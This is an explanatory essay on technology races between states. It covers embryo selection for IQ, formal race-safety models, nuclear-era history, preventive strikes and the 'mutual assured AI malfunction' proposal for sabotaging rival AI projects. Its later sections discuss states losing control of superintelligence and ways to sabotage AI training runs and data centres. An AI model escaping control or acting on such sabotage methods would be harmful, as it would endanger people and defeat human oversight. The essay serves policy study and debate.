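3. The highest of ten random draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean.
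4. The expected gain is therefore 7.5 × 1.54, or about 11.5 points.

The gain in IQ grows more slowly as the number of embryos increases. Choosing the best of two would add 4.2 points, and choosing the best of 100 would add 18.8. These figures are upper limits because they assume that the test predicts the genetic part of IQ perfectly, that every embryo could become a healthy baby, and that parents choose only on IQ.

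Real tests are much less accurate. In 2019 Ehud Karavani and colleagues calculated that choosing among ten embryos with the genetic scores then available would raise a child's expected IQ by about 2.5 points. The scores have improved since, but they predict differences between siblings less well than differences between strangers, and they are less accurate for people whose ancestry differs from that of the people studied.

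Small gains in average IQ could still matter for research, because they have a larger effect on the number of people with very high scores. On Shulman and Bostrom's assumptions, selecting the best of ten embryos would raise the share of children with an IQ above 145 from about 1 in 740 to about 1 in 140. A government that expected scientific talent to decide its future might find embryo selection attractive.

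Companies already sell genetic tests for embryos. Orchid, a Californian company, began offering whole-genome screening in 2023 for about $2,500 an embryo, mainly to look for disease. In October 2024 The Guardian reported that Heliospect, another American start-up, was charging up to $50,000 to test 100 embryos and claiming gains of more than six IQ points. In 2025 Nucleus Genomics began selling a service that also lets parents compare embryos by predicted intelligence. The American College of Medical Genetics and Genomics advised in 2024 that this kind of screening was not ready for clinical use. Nobody can check the IQ claims directly yet, because the children are too young.

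### Why an army would not hurry

If a state began selecting embryos in 2027, the first children would be born in 2028 and turn 18 in 2046. The best of them might be leading research teams or commanding battalions in the 2060s. A rival that started three years later would face the same wait and so remain three years behind, but such a long wait greatly weakens the reasons for seeking a lead.

The first state to start such a programme would pay for it for about twenty years before it produced any recruits. A rival that discovered the programme in its third year would have more than fifteen years to respond before the programme had any military effect. The rival could copy it, perhaps by buying the same tests from the same companies, or invest in weapons that would be ready sooner. By the 2040s AI may also do much of the work for which a state would want cleverer people. Given the long delay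 and the chance that the recruits would not be needed, few defence ministers would give up drones now to fund the programme.

An army would also have little control over the result. A democratic government can't make parents use fertility treatment or make their children enlist. An authoritarian one could apply more pressure, but it would need many thousands of families for a noticeable effect, and a programme that large would be very hard to keep secret. A state is more likely to subsidise embryo selection to help its economy than to run it as a weapons programme, and in that case civilians would have it first.

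### What armies plan for soldiers

Armies are much more interested in enhancing people who have already enlisted. DARPA has invited proposals on reducing fatigue, improving soldiers' mental resilience and monitoring their bodies continuously, according to Defence Blog's *Pentagon seeks AI-driven bio solutions to protect troops*. The US Air Force is studying gut bacteria for signs of stress, hoping to develop probiotics that keep people alert. Both efforts are at the research stage. A 2019 study for the US Army judged that implants to improve sight, hearing and muscle control, and direct links between brains and machines, would be technically feasible by 2050 or earlier.

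NSCEB's most dramatic warning was of "genetically enhanced PLA super-soldiers with fused human and artificial intelligence". John Ratcliffe, then the US director of national intelligence, wrote in December 2020 that China had tested biological enhancements on its troops. He published no evidence, and China denied the claim. Genetic changes to an adult are much harder than changes to an embryo, and no public evidence shows that any army has fielded them. A state can hide such work, as the Soviet Union hid its huge biological programme, but suspicions about a rival can also be wrong. Soviet officials justified their programme with an American one that did not exist.

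Some governments have set limits in advance. France's military ethics committee approved research on enhanced soldiers in December 2020 but ruled out changes that would weaken a soldier's free will or make it hard to return to civilian life. NSCEB recommended that Congress make the Pentagon define its own principles, which could cover informed consent, whether a treatment can be reversed and whether children would inherit its effects. Consent is a particular problem in an army because a soldier may volunteer for a new treatment to please the officer who decides on promotions.

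The enhancements that armies have used on a large scale are drugs, and civilians often had them first. A German company began selling the methamphetamine Pervitin to the public in 1938. The German military ordered 35 million tablets of Pervitin and a similar drug for the invasion of France in 1940. It later restricted their use when doctors saw how much soldiers needed to recover afterwards.

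## How a military lead changes caution and secrecy in a race

A state that is ahead in developing a dangerous technology can use some of its lead time to make the technology safer. If a rival is close behind, the state may skip that work to avoid losing. Getting a technology to the armed forces first could therefore make a race safer, but this depends largely on how hostile the rivals are and what they know about each other.

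### The "Racing to the Precipice" model

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, set out a simple mathematical model of this choice. They had AI in mind, but the model fits any race with a large reward for finishing first. It works as follows:

1. Several teams compete to build a powerful technology. Each has a fixed level of capability.
2. Each team chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow it down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level.
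3. The team with the highest score always wins and uses the technology first.
4. The winner's safety level is the probability that the technology works as intended. At a level of 0.7, there is a 30% chance of a disaster, which harms every team equally.
5. A team values its own safe win at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe win at 1 minus its enmity, which is how much it minds the rival winning. At enmity 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at enmity 1 a rival's safe win is as bad as a disaster.

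Suppose there are two teams and each knows the other's capability. The leader's capability is higher by an amount D, and it chooses a safety level of s. With enmity e, the follower has two options:

- It can accept defeat. The leader's technology works with probability s, and the follower values that result at 1 − e, so it can expect s(1 − e).
- It can overtake. To get the higher score it must choose a safety level just below s − D, so it can expect slightly less than s − D.

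The leader keeps its place as long as overtaking is no better for the follower than accepting defeat. If s is the leader's safety level, D is its lead and e is enmity, this requires s − D ≤ s(1 − e), or s ≤ D/e. The leader wants to be as safe as it can without losing, so it chooses a safety level of D/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is the result Armstrong and colleagues give.

The table applies the formula to three invented cases.

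| Case | Lead | Enmity | Leader's safety level | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small lead, mild hostility | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 50% |
| Larger lead, strong hostility | 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.33 | 67% |
| Even larger lead, strong hostility | 0.45 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 50% |

A larger military lead can fail to make up for greater enmity. The top row might describe two companies competing for customers, and the middle row two armies preparing for war. The leading army is three times as far ahead as the leading company, but it takes fewer precautions because enmity is four and a half times as high. It would need a lead of 0.45 to be as careful as the company.

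The lead in this model is a gap in capability, but a lead in time can be roughly converted into one. If full precautions would delay a project by ten months, a three-month lead is equivalent to a gap of about 0.3. At enmity 0.9, the leader would then get only a third of the way to complete safety. If better methods cut the safety work to three months, the same lead would be long enough to do all of it. An army that is slow to field a technology has less time to spare for safety work, even if it got access early.

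### More teams and more information

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous, because the second-best team is likely to be closer to the best. The average chance of disaster rises from 67% with two teams to 83% with five if enmity is 1, capabilities are drawn at random between 0 and 1, and every team knows all the teams' capabilities.

This seems to favour military projects, since few states could run one. Tomasik (2013), in *International Cooperation vs. AI Arms Race*, thought a race between governments could easily be better than one among a dozen private developers, who might find it impossible to coordinate. But greater hostility could cancel the benefit. In Armstrong and colleagues' formula, cutting the number of teams from five to two lowers the average risk as much as halving enmity does, provided that capabilities vary by no more than the level of enmity. So the risk would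 stay the same if two national projects replaced five companies but were twice as hostile to each other as the companies had been.

More teams generally make a race more dangerous, but they can make it safer when each team knows only its own capability and capabilities vary widely. Only weak teams cut corners in that situation, and the more teams there are, the less likely a weak one is to win.

Information can increase the danger. For two teams with enmity 1 and capabilities between 0 and 2, the risk of disaster is zero if neither team knows either capability, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both. A team that knows a rival is just behind has a strong reason to cut corners, but without any information it can't tell whether doing so would help.

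However, Armstrong and colleagues found that when enmity is low and capabilities vary little, it can be safer for teams to know each other's capabilities than only their own. They also warned that secrecy can make it harder for rivals to build the trust they would need to agree to slow down.

### What later models change

The model leaves out a great deal, and some of these gaps matter for the main result. In the model, no team gets lucky, learns anything new, steals a design, or pauses and starts again. Only the winner can cause a disaster, and every team judges the risk correctly.

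Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, added luck to the race model. They call a race decisive if a small advantage in performance makes a large difference to the chance of winning. In their formula, a state whose performance is 0.3 higher than its rival's wins 57% of the time when decisiveness is 1 and 95% of the time when it is 10. As decisiveness increases without limit, their result approaches that of Armstrong and colleagues, where the leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity.

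More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because cutting corners is more likely to change who wins. Emery-Xu and colleagues found that openness about capabilities is riskier than secrecy only when a race is highly decisive. In other races openness is safer, partly because states compete less when they can see that their capabilities are far apart.

They also let the loser cause disasters, as could happen if both states test the technology. (In 1979 anthrax leaked from a Soviet weapons plant in Sverdlovsk and killed dozens of people.) The added risk makes the race more dangerous, because even a careful leader could suffer from its rival's accident. Each state's own precautions therefore protect it less, so it takes fewer of them.

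In *Safety Not Guaranteed* (2022), Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe added learning over time by letting a state use a technology early or wait until it understands the risks better. They found that a lead can increase the shared risk. When the two sides are very hostile and the follower is fairly capable, the follower will gamble on an unsafe version, and the shared risk falls if it catches up. When the sides are less hostile, or the follower is weak, the follower holds back unless it catches up. A military lead could therefore be most dangerous when it is large enough to make a very hostile rival desperate but too small to make that rival give up.

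Safety research can also increase the risk of disaster in this model. Suppose two states hold back a weapon because using it would carry a 30% chance of disaster. Researchers reduce that chance to 10%, and one of the states decides to use the weapon. The risk of disaster has then risen from zero to 10%.

Another change is to assume that a disaster would be much worse for a state than losing the race. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states that choose whether to race to superintelligence or pause. If they are nearly level and fear losing more than disaster, both race. If one is clearly ahead, it may pause while the other keeps racing because it sees a chance to overtake. If both consider the potential disaster bad enough, both pause. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) argues, more pessimistically, that states may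 race however large the catastrophe could be if they see coming second as infinitely bad.

These models differ mainly in their assumptions about what governments fear most, which mathematics can't settle. Rendall and colleagues warn that officials could come to accept a double-digit chance of losing control of AI if they saw falling behind a rival as unacceptable.

### Pausing and hidden progress

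In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for AI companies to slow down so that safety research could catch up, and other American AI leaders soon supported the idea. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) asked when two competing companies would slow down without government intervention. In their model, safety research advances at a steady rate, and a disaster becomes possible once either company's technology gets ahead of safety research. Each company can speed up, pause and start again at any time.

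They found that both companies race if the risk is low and hold back if it is high enough. In the cautious case, a company with a lead may race a certain distance beyond what is safe, then pause until safety research or its rival catches up. This caution is easier to sustain when safety research moves faster and when the companies care more about future profits.

Secrecy makes a truce between rivals harder to keep. If a company can hide its progress for a while, it can build a larger lead before its rival notices and responds, so it gains more by cheating. Armstrong and colleagues found that ignorance can make a race safer, but they modelled a single decision, in which a team that knows less has less reason to cut corners. Fudenberg and Koh modelled a continuing relationship, in which each side has to see what the other is doing in order to punish cheating. Secrecy might therefore make a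 short race safer but still break a long truce. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, whose armed forces would probably hide more than companies do.

### The German bomb

Fear of a German atomic bomb was one of the main reasons for the Manhattan Project. In August 1939 Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that nuclear fission could lead to extremely powerful bombs. The Allies knew little about Germany's progress and assumed the worst. But early in 1942 the German army concluded that a bomb would not be ready in time to affect the war. It handed the work to civilian researchers, who never built a reactor that could sustain a chain reaction.

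The United States was far ahead of Germany in the race to build an atomic bomb but did not know it. In November 1944, an American intelligence team following the Allied armies found papers in Strasbourg that showed how little progress the Germans had made. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos soon afterwards because he no longer saw a reason for the work. Almost all his colleagues stayed. Germany surrendered in May 1945, and the Americans tested their bomb in July. Einstein said in 1947 that he would have done nothing for the bomb if he had known that the Germans would fail.

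This history is better evidence that a mistaken belief about a rival can start a race than that accurate information will stop one. By late 1944 the project was close to success, the war with Japan continued, and some officials were already thinking about the Soviet Union.

The scientists took some dangers seriously despite their fear of Germany. In 1942 Edward Teller suggested that a nuclear explosion might set fire to the atmosphere. His colleagues calculated that this was extremely unlikely, though some worried about it until the test. Arthur Compton, who ran the project's work on plutonium, later said it would have been better to accept Nazi rule than to risk ending humanity. That view corresponds to an enmity below 1 in the model.

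Emery-Xu and colleagues see the race to build the atomic bomb as one that became more decisive over time. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for officials to forecast how long the work would take. Spending then rose sharply, to 0.4% of American GDP by 1944. This fits their theory, but the better estimates would have justified more spending even without a rival, so the case is weak evidence that decisiveness made anyone less careful.

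### The Soviet crash programme

After the war the United States had a real lead, and the Soviet Union responded by speeding up. On 20 August 1945, two weeks after the bombing of Hiroshima, Stalin put his secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a crash programme to build a bomb. Spies, most importantly the Los Alamos physicist Klaus Fuchs, had already sent Moscow a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb. Beria insisted on copying the American design because he knew it worked, although his own scientists were developing a more efficient one. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite an estimate that spying saved the Soviet Union a year or two, so the four-year American monopoly might otherwise have lasted five or six.

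The Soviet Union badly neglected safety at its first plutonium plant, in the Urals, where many workers received dangerous doses of radiation. From 1949 the plant poured radioactive waste into the Techa River, which supplied water to thousands of villagers. Officials did not warn them for years, because the plant was secret. This fits what the models predict for a determined follower. But Stalin's government was careless with workers' lives in many industries, so the race explains only part of the neglect.

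Soviet secrecy also misled the Americans about how much time they had. In the summer of 1949, the CIA thought the Soviet Union would most likely get the bomb in mid-1953, but the Soviets tested one that August. If the United States had planned to use those four years to proceed cautiously, it would have lost its lead before they were over. President Truman responded to the test in January 1950 by announcing that work on the hydrogen bomb would go ahead.

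### The missile gap

In the late 1950s the Soviet Union claimed a lead it did not have. In 1957 its leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, the Soviet leadership hoped the Americans would think themselves too far behind to compete. The US Air Force did believe that the Soviet Union could have hundreds of long-range missiles as early as 1959, but the United States responded by building faster. In 1961 American intelligence learned that the Soviet Union had only four such missiles, while the United States had 40.

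Emery-Xu and colleagues argue that the missile race might not have happened if the Soviet Union had credibly shared its true capabilities. That is plausible for the years before 1961. But the Americans kept building after they learned the truth and had more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, according to the same paper. Robert McNamara, the defence secretary for most of that time, said in 1967 that the country would have needed fewer if it had known more about Soviet plans. He could not infer those plans from the number of missiles the Soviets already had.

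The missile gap is only an indirect test of the models, because it was mostly about how many weapons to build and not about skipping safety work. A better example of haste came after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, in October 1957. The Soviet Union was visibly ahead, with the United States close behind. The United States hurried to launch its own satellite, and its first attempt exploded on the launch pad in December. South Africa, by contrast, built six atomic bombs in secret, and this did not set off a race with its neighbours. Emery-Xu and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate their model, so they can't show how often the model is right.

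### Why a race might defeat itself

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman accept for the sake of argument that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive strategic advantage. They argue that this assumption, the main reason for racing, is also a reason not to race:

- A system that could defeat every army in the world would also be a mortal threat to the state that built it, if that state lost control of it.
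- Loss of control becomes more likely too, because the extremely fast progress needed for such an advantage leaves little time to work out how to control the system.
- If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have overwhelming power over their fellow citizens. The United States might win the race and lose its democracy.

Secrecy does not solve the problem. If a rival's spies can get into the project, the rival can keep up. If they can't, the rival may attack the project instead. A rival that expected to win might neither spy nor attack, but then the race would be so close that the leader would have no time to spare for safety.

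Katzke and Futerman think the race is a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other will. In their illustrative payoffs, each state gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Many people instead see the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each state does better by racing whatever the other does.

With these numbers, if the chance that the rival holds back is p, holding back is worth 10p on average and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), or 1 + p. Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above 1/9, or about 11%. A state would need only that much trust in its rival, so even a poor system for checking on the rival might be enough.

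The answer depends on the payoffs. If mutual restraint were worth 3 instead of 10, a state would have to be more than 50% confident that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. If winning alone were worth more than mutual restraint, the state would race whatever its rival did. A government that was sure it could control superintelligence might well prefer winning alone, so the argument applies only to governments that take the dangers seriously.

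Even those governments might race if they distrust each other enough. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build it and then either lose control or dominate the world. If American officials consider these outcomes equally bad, building looks safer. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) adds that racing makes opponents more likely to race, so a state that starts a race out of fear may create much of the danger itself.

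### The case for one well-guarded project

The best argument on the other side is that a long lead would give a state time to be careful. Aschenbrenner makes this argument in Situational Awareness, where he contrasts a two-year lead with a two-month lead that leaves no margin for safety. With two years, the leader could slow down at the most dangerous stage and still finish first. Armstrong and colleagues' formula supports this, since it allows a leader to choose complete safety once its lead is as large as the enmity between the competitors.

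A single state project might get such a lead by combining the staff and chips of several companies, which could also end the race between them. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses an illustrative model of American AI companies to study the period between AI that can automate machine learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing companies get through this period in 18 months. A rule that bound all three to the pace that was jointly best for them would stretch it to 69 months. If only one company slowed down, the others would slow only part of the way, so the benefit would be much smaller. A project that absorbed all three could choose the slower pace, but only if no foreign rival was close behind.

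The lead might also grow by itself. Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025), in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*, describe the view that once AI systems do most AI research, the gap between the leader and its rivals will keep widening. They quote Aschenbrenner's plan for using this lead, in which the United States, once it was clearly going to win, would offer China non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for limits on the technology.

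The United States tried something similar with the atomic bomb. In June 1946, when no other country had one, it proposed that an international authority control all dangerous nuclear work. The United States would give up its own bombs only after the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first, and the talks failed. A state with superintelligence might have far more bargaining power than the United States had with a handful of bombs. But China, like the Soviet Union, would have to trust the leader to keep its promises later.

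Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* agrees that a single project would reduce racing between Western developers and might be easier to protect from spies. The effect on China is less clear, because China might try harder to steal the technology or to slow American work by blockading Taiwan. Forethought also expects that a project meant to beat China would be politically harder to pause, even with a larger lead. The Manhattan Project, for example, did not slow down when its leaders learned that Germany was far behind.

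Secrecy would also make errors harder to notice. Rendall and colleagues expect racing to hinder cooperation on safety research and to make states more secretive, which would limit public debate about the risks. A secretive project could try to compensate by appointing its own independent critics, but they would work for the same government that wanted to win. Forethought is very unsure whether one project would be better than several, but tentatively guesses that it would be worse because it would concentrate too much power.

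## When a rival would attack or sabotage the leader

A state falling behind in a race can try to catch up, or it can try to stop the leader by bombing its laboratories, hacking its computers or recruiting its staff. States have used such methods against nuclear programmes several times. Whether a state would use them against an AI project depends mainly on how much and how quickly the project would strengthen its owner, and on what the attacker would stand to lose.

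### The commitment problem

War destroys things that both sides want, so two states should usually be able to find a deal that each prefers to fighting. *War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) explains why they may still fight, even if each knows exactly how strong the other is. A state that is about to become stronger can promise to treat its rival well later, but no court will enforce the promise, and the state will have good reason to demand more once it is stronger. Its rival can foresee this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

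Suppose a rising state and a declining state dispute something worth 1 in each of two periods. A war in the first period would decide who holds it in both. War in either period would do the declining state damage worth c. The rising state would win a war in the first period with probability 0.4 and a war in the second with probability 0.9.

1. If the declining state fights now, it wins both stakes with probability 0.6. War is therefore worth 2 × 0.6 − c, or 1.2 − c.
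2. If it doesn't fight, the most the rising state can give it now is the whole of the first stake, which is worth 1.
3. In the second period, the rising state needs to offer only what its rival could get by fighting then, which is 0.1 − c.
4. The best peaceful offer is therefore worth 1.1 − c. This is less than 1.2 − c, so the declining state fights.

Both states would do better if the rising state could bind itself to hand over 0.2 in the second period. The declining state would then get 1.2 without fighting. The rising state would keep 0.8, which is what it could expect from a war now before subtracting its own costs. The deal fails because the rising state could break its promise in the second period and the declining state could do little about it.

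A smaller shift in power would not cause a war. If the rising state's chance of winning goes up only to 0.7, the second period is worth 0.3 − c to the declining state, and peace is worth 1.3 − c. The declining state then prefers to accept its decline.

### How the cost of war changes the choice

The declining state can always give up the second stake instead of fighting for it, so its second-period payoff can't fall below 0. Peace is therefore worth at least 1 to that state, and even when the chance rises to 0.9, the state does better by going to war only if c is less than 0.2.

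| Cost of war (c) | Fighting now | Peace, if the rival's chance rises to 0.9 | Peace, if it rises to 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.15 | 1.05 | 1.25 |
| 0.15 | 1.05 | 1.00 | 1.15 |
| 0.25 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| 10 | −8.8 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The last row might represent a nuclear war, in which the damage would far outweigh the value of anything the two states were arguing about. The declining state then has no reason to fight, however much stronger its rival is about to become.

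Powell reaches a similar result for a dispute that goes on indefinitely between patient states. If war destroys a share d of the disputed value, a state gains from preventive war when the rise in its rival's chance of winning, multiplied by 1 − d, is greater than d. If war destroys a fifth of the value, the chance has to rise by more than 0.25. If war destroys half, the chance would have to rise by more than 1, which is impossible.

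Nuclear states could regain a motive to attack if they feared a worse defeat or could keep the attack limited. The example assumes that the declining state can lose only the stake, but a government might think that a rival with superintelligence would destroy it. If it valued that outcome at −5, peace would be worth 1 − 5, or −4, and it would fight at any cost below 5.2. A limited strike with a 1% chance of starting a nuclear war that costs 10 has an expected cost of only 0.1. That is low enough to make the strike worthwhile in the first example, as long as it settles the dispute as surely as a war would and has no other costs. Katzke and Futerman warn that an attack with conventional weapons or hacking may be more likely precisely because it looks less likely to provoke full retaliation.

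It is also unclear how often power shifts far and fast enough to lead to a preventive war. Powell, in *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict*, acknowledges that the required shift seems suspiciously large, because a state that sees itself weakening can usually spend more on weapons. A country behind in AI could buy more chips, copy open-weight models or build more missiles, each of which would make the shift smaller and a preventive war less attractive.

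### Detection and mistaken attacks

In Powell's example, both states can see the shift coming. Debs and Monteiro (2013), in *What Caused the Iraq War?*, consider a state that can pay now for a weapon that will make it stronger later. They find that there would be no war if its rival could always detect the programme, however powerful the weapon. The rival would threaten to attack as soon as work began, so the state would not spend the money. War becomes possible when the state might be able to build the weapon in secret.

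Secrecy can prevent an attack, because a rival won't attack a programme it doesn't know about. But a rival that is unsure whether a programme exists may attack even when there is none. Roughly, an attack looks worthwhile if the chance that the programme is real, multiplied by the harm it would do, is greater than the expected losses from attacking. If officials think the harm would be 100 times those losses, they need to be only a little more than 1% sure that the programme is real.

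Debs and Monteiro explain the American invasion of Iraq in March 2003 in this way. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, American officials trusted their intelligence agencies less to spot threats in time, and they feared that Iraq might give a nuclear weapon to terrorists. They expected a war with a non-nuclear Iraq to cost much less than deterring a nuclear one. United Nations inspectors returned to Iraq in late 2002, but their findings were ambiguous. After the invasion, it became clear that Iraq had no nuclear weapons and no consistent programme to build them.

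North Korea did have a nuclear weapons programme at the time, but it could have caused terrible damage to South Korea with conventional artillery. Debs and Monteiro argue that the United States attacked Iraq rather than North Korea because it expected a war with Iraq to bring much smaller losses.

The political scientist David Lake thinks they make the decision sound too rational. He argues that American officials ignored evidence that Iraq had ended its weapons programme and did not try hard enough to find out how difficult a war would be. If he is right, mistaken attacks are more likely than a model of rational governments predicts, because officials who want to attack can convince themselves that the threat is real and that the war would be easy.

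### The American nuclear monopoly

Between 1945 and 1949, the United States had the only atomic bombs and knew that the Soviet Union would eventually build its own. In Powell's terms, the United States was the declining state, even though it was far ahead, because its advantage was about to shrink. Some people wanted to use the monopoly while it lasted. The philosopher Bertrand Russell suggested threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control of atomic energy.

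However, the United States could not be confident of winning. It had only nine bombs in mid-1946 and about 50 in mid-1948, and specialists needed about two days to assemble each one. In May 1949 a committee of American officers estimated that atomic attacks on 70 Soviet cities would reduce the country's industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. The committee did not expect the attacks to make the Soviet Union surrender or to stop its army from overrunning Western Europe.

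American intelligence also expected the first Soviet bomb several years later than it came, so the problem seemed less urgent. Many officials thought an unprovoked attack would be wrong, and the country had just sent most of its wartime army home. In April 1950, after the Soviet test, a major review of American strategy rejected preventive war on moral and military grounds. The case fits Powell's theory, but we can't tell from it whether the losses a war would bring mattered more than moral objections or bad intelligence.

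American officials considered a preventive attack again in 1963 and 1964, this time on China's nuclear plants. They decided against it, partly because some judged that a small Chinese arsenal would not change the balance of power much.

### Osirak and Stuxnet

Israel had a much easier target in 1981. On 7 June its aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad that was not yet running. Iraq was already at war with Iran and did not retaliate.

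Israel's 1981 raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor removed one possible source of plutonium for a bomb, but Saddam Hussein then put far more effort into enriching uranium in secret. The staff of Iraq's nuclear weapons programme grew from about 400 to about 7,000 in the following years, and outsiders discovered its scale only after the 1991 Gulf War. Saddam might have expanded the programme anyway, but after the raid its work was hidden from foreign inspectors, who had been able to visit the reactor.

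Israel had a better result in Syria, where it bombed a reactor in September 2007. Syria did not retaliate, and there is no public evidence that it rebuilt. Israel did not admit to the attack for more than ten years, which made it easier for the Syrian government to do nothing without losing face.

Sabotage can be even harder to detect. The Stuxnet worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's Natanz enrichment plant while showing the operators normal readings. Iran replaced about 1,000 of its roughly 9,000 centrifuges in late 2009 and early 2010. By late 2013 it had about 19,000 installed. Estimates of how long the worm delayed Iran's enrichment program range from almost no time to about two years.

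A delay of that length could matter much more in AI than it did in Iran's nuclear programme. If the leader is only three to seven months ahead, a six-month delay could erase its whole lead. A saboteur would only need to delay the project until its own side caught up.

### The attacks on Iran since 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killing its nuclear scientists. Nine days later American aircraft dropped 14 of the largest conventional bunker-busting bombs on the enrichment plants at Fordow and Natanz, and a submarine fired missiles at a third site, near Isfahan. Iran fired missiles at an American base in Qatar after giving warning, and a ceasefire followed the next day.

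The attacks did severe damage, but American officials disagreed about how long they would delay Iran's nuclear program. The Pentagon's intelligence agency initially estimated a few months, while a Pentagon spokesman later said up to two years. Before the attacks Iran had about 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Iran suspended cooperation with the International Atomic Energy Agency in July, and the agency could no longer verify where the uranium was.

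The attacks therefore destroyed much of Iran's equipment but left outsiders knowing less about what remained. They did not settle the dispute either, and the United States and Israel went to war with Iran again on 28 February 2026. In 2013 Debs and Monteiro predicted that a limited strike was highly unlikely to end Iran's programme and might intensify it. The first part of that prediction has held up well, but the second is harder to judge because Iran had strong reasons both to speed up the programme and to avoid provoking another attack.

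None of the countries bombed or sabotaged in these cases had nuclear weapons. The cases are good evidence that states will attack a rival's technology when they can do so at little risk, but weak evidence about what China and the United States, which both have nuclear weapons, would do to each other.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) expect nuclear powers to threaten each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, describes "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), in which rivals sabotage any state's "aggressive bid for unilateral AI dominance". If every state expects this, all should be deterred from making such a bid.

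The name echoes mutual assured destruction, in which a nuclear power deters an attack by threatening to retaliate afterwards, but under MAIM rivals act before superintelligence exists. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, argue that the threat works even if the victim can't prove who sabotaged its project, because the project is lost either way. They compare MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

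The argument is that rivals have a reason to interfere with a state building superintelligence, whether or not that state would keep control of it. A state that keeps control may gain a decisive strategic advantage, and one that loses control puts everyone in danger.

A rival must also be able to detect the project in advance. Frontier AI needs enormous data centres that give off a lot of heat, and Hendrycks and Khoja describe security at most AI companies as "remarkably lax". They propose treating an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems develop the next generation of AI entirely on their own, as a warning sign.

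For a rival to attack or sabotage the project, the project must also be vulnerable. Its owner can't easily put huge data centres underground, and rivals could cut off supplies of advanced chips for months or years. The owner could protect itself better, but that would take time and money away from the race.

Finally, rivals must be able to escalate in steps. They could start with spying and covert sabotage, such as tampering with a training run, then move on to open cyberattacks on a data centre's power or cooling, and bomb it only as a last resort. Hendrycks and colleagues also want governments to tell each other which projects they would attack, and to build data centres away from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people.

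MAIM resembles Debs and Monteiro's finding about detection. If rivals can see a dangerous project early and stop it without much loss to themselves, nobody should bother to start one, and no attack should be necessary. Like that finding, MAIM is weak because it depends on very good information.

### Whether rivals could see enough

AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) gives four reasons to doubt that they could:

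- Chips and data centres are poor measures of progress, because a better algorithm can matter as much. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025.
- A breakthrough might come too fast for spies to report it and governments to respond.
- Many laboratories at many sites are harder to watch than one project.
- Spying good enough to measure a rival's progress is also good enough to steal its methods, so the rival may see it as an attack.

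If China bought a large number of chips for ordinary cloud services, officials might mistake this for a transformative AI project and try to sabotage it. They might also fail to notice a new method until it was too late to act. Fear of being attacked could also make each side want to attack first. In Powell's model, this works like a shift in power because a state that gives up the chance to strike first hands that chance to its rival.

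Hendrycks and Khoja reply that poor information makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without MAIM. They say most projections have an intelligence recursion taking months or years to reach superintelligence, which is long enough to act. They also argue that a threat doesn't need a precise threshold. American generals have said they might respond to a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons, without defining how devastating it would have to be, and nobody has tested the limit.

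The first reply is fair, but it is a weak defence of MAIM as a policy, because a government that has prepared to sabotage its rival will be quicker to act on a mistake than one that has not. The comparison with cyberattacks is also imperfect. Everyone notices when a power grid goes down, but an intelligence recursion could begin inside a data centre without any change visible from outside.

### Whether the threat is believable

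In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford doubts that China or the United States could get far enough ahead to justify such threats, since the two are probably only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that automated research could turn a gap of months into an overwhelming lead, as Aschenbrenner also argues.

The American think tank RAND has published some of the most detailed criticism. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr argues that neither country could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He also sees no obvious moment when an attack would be justified. In an earlier essay, he and two RAND colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror". They added that the threat of attack might not deter anyone, because a state would lose about as much by giving up its project as by having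 a rival destroy it.

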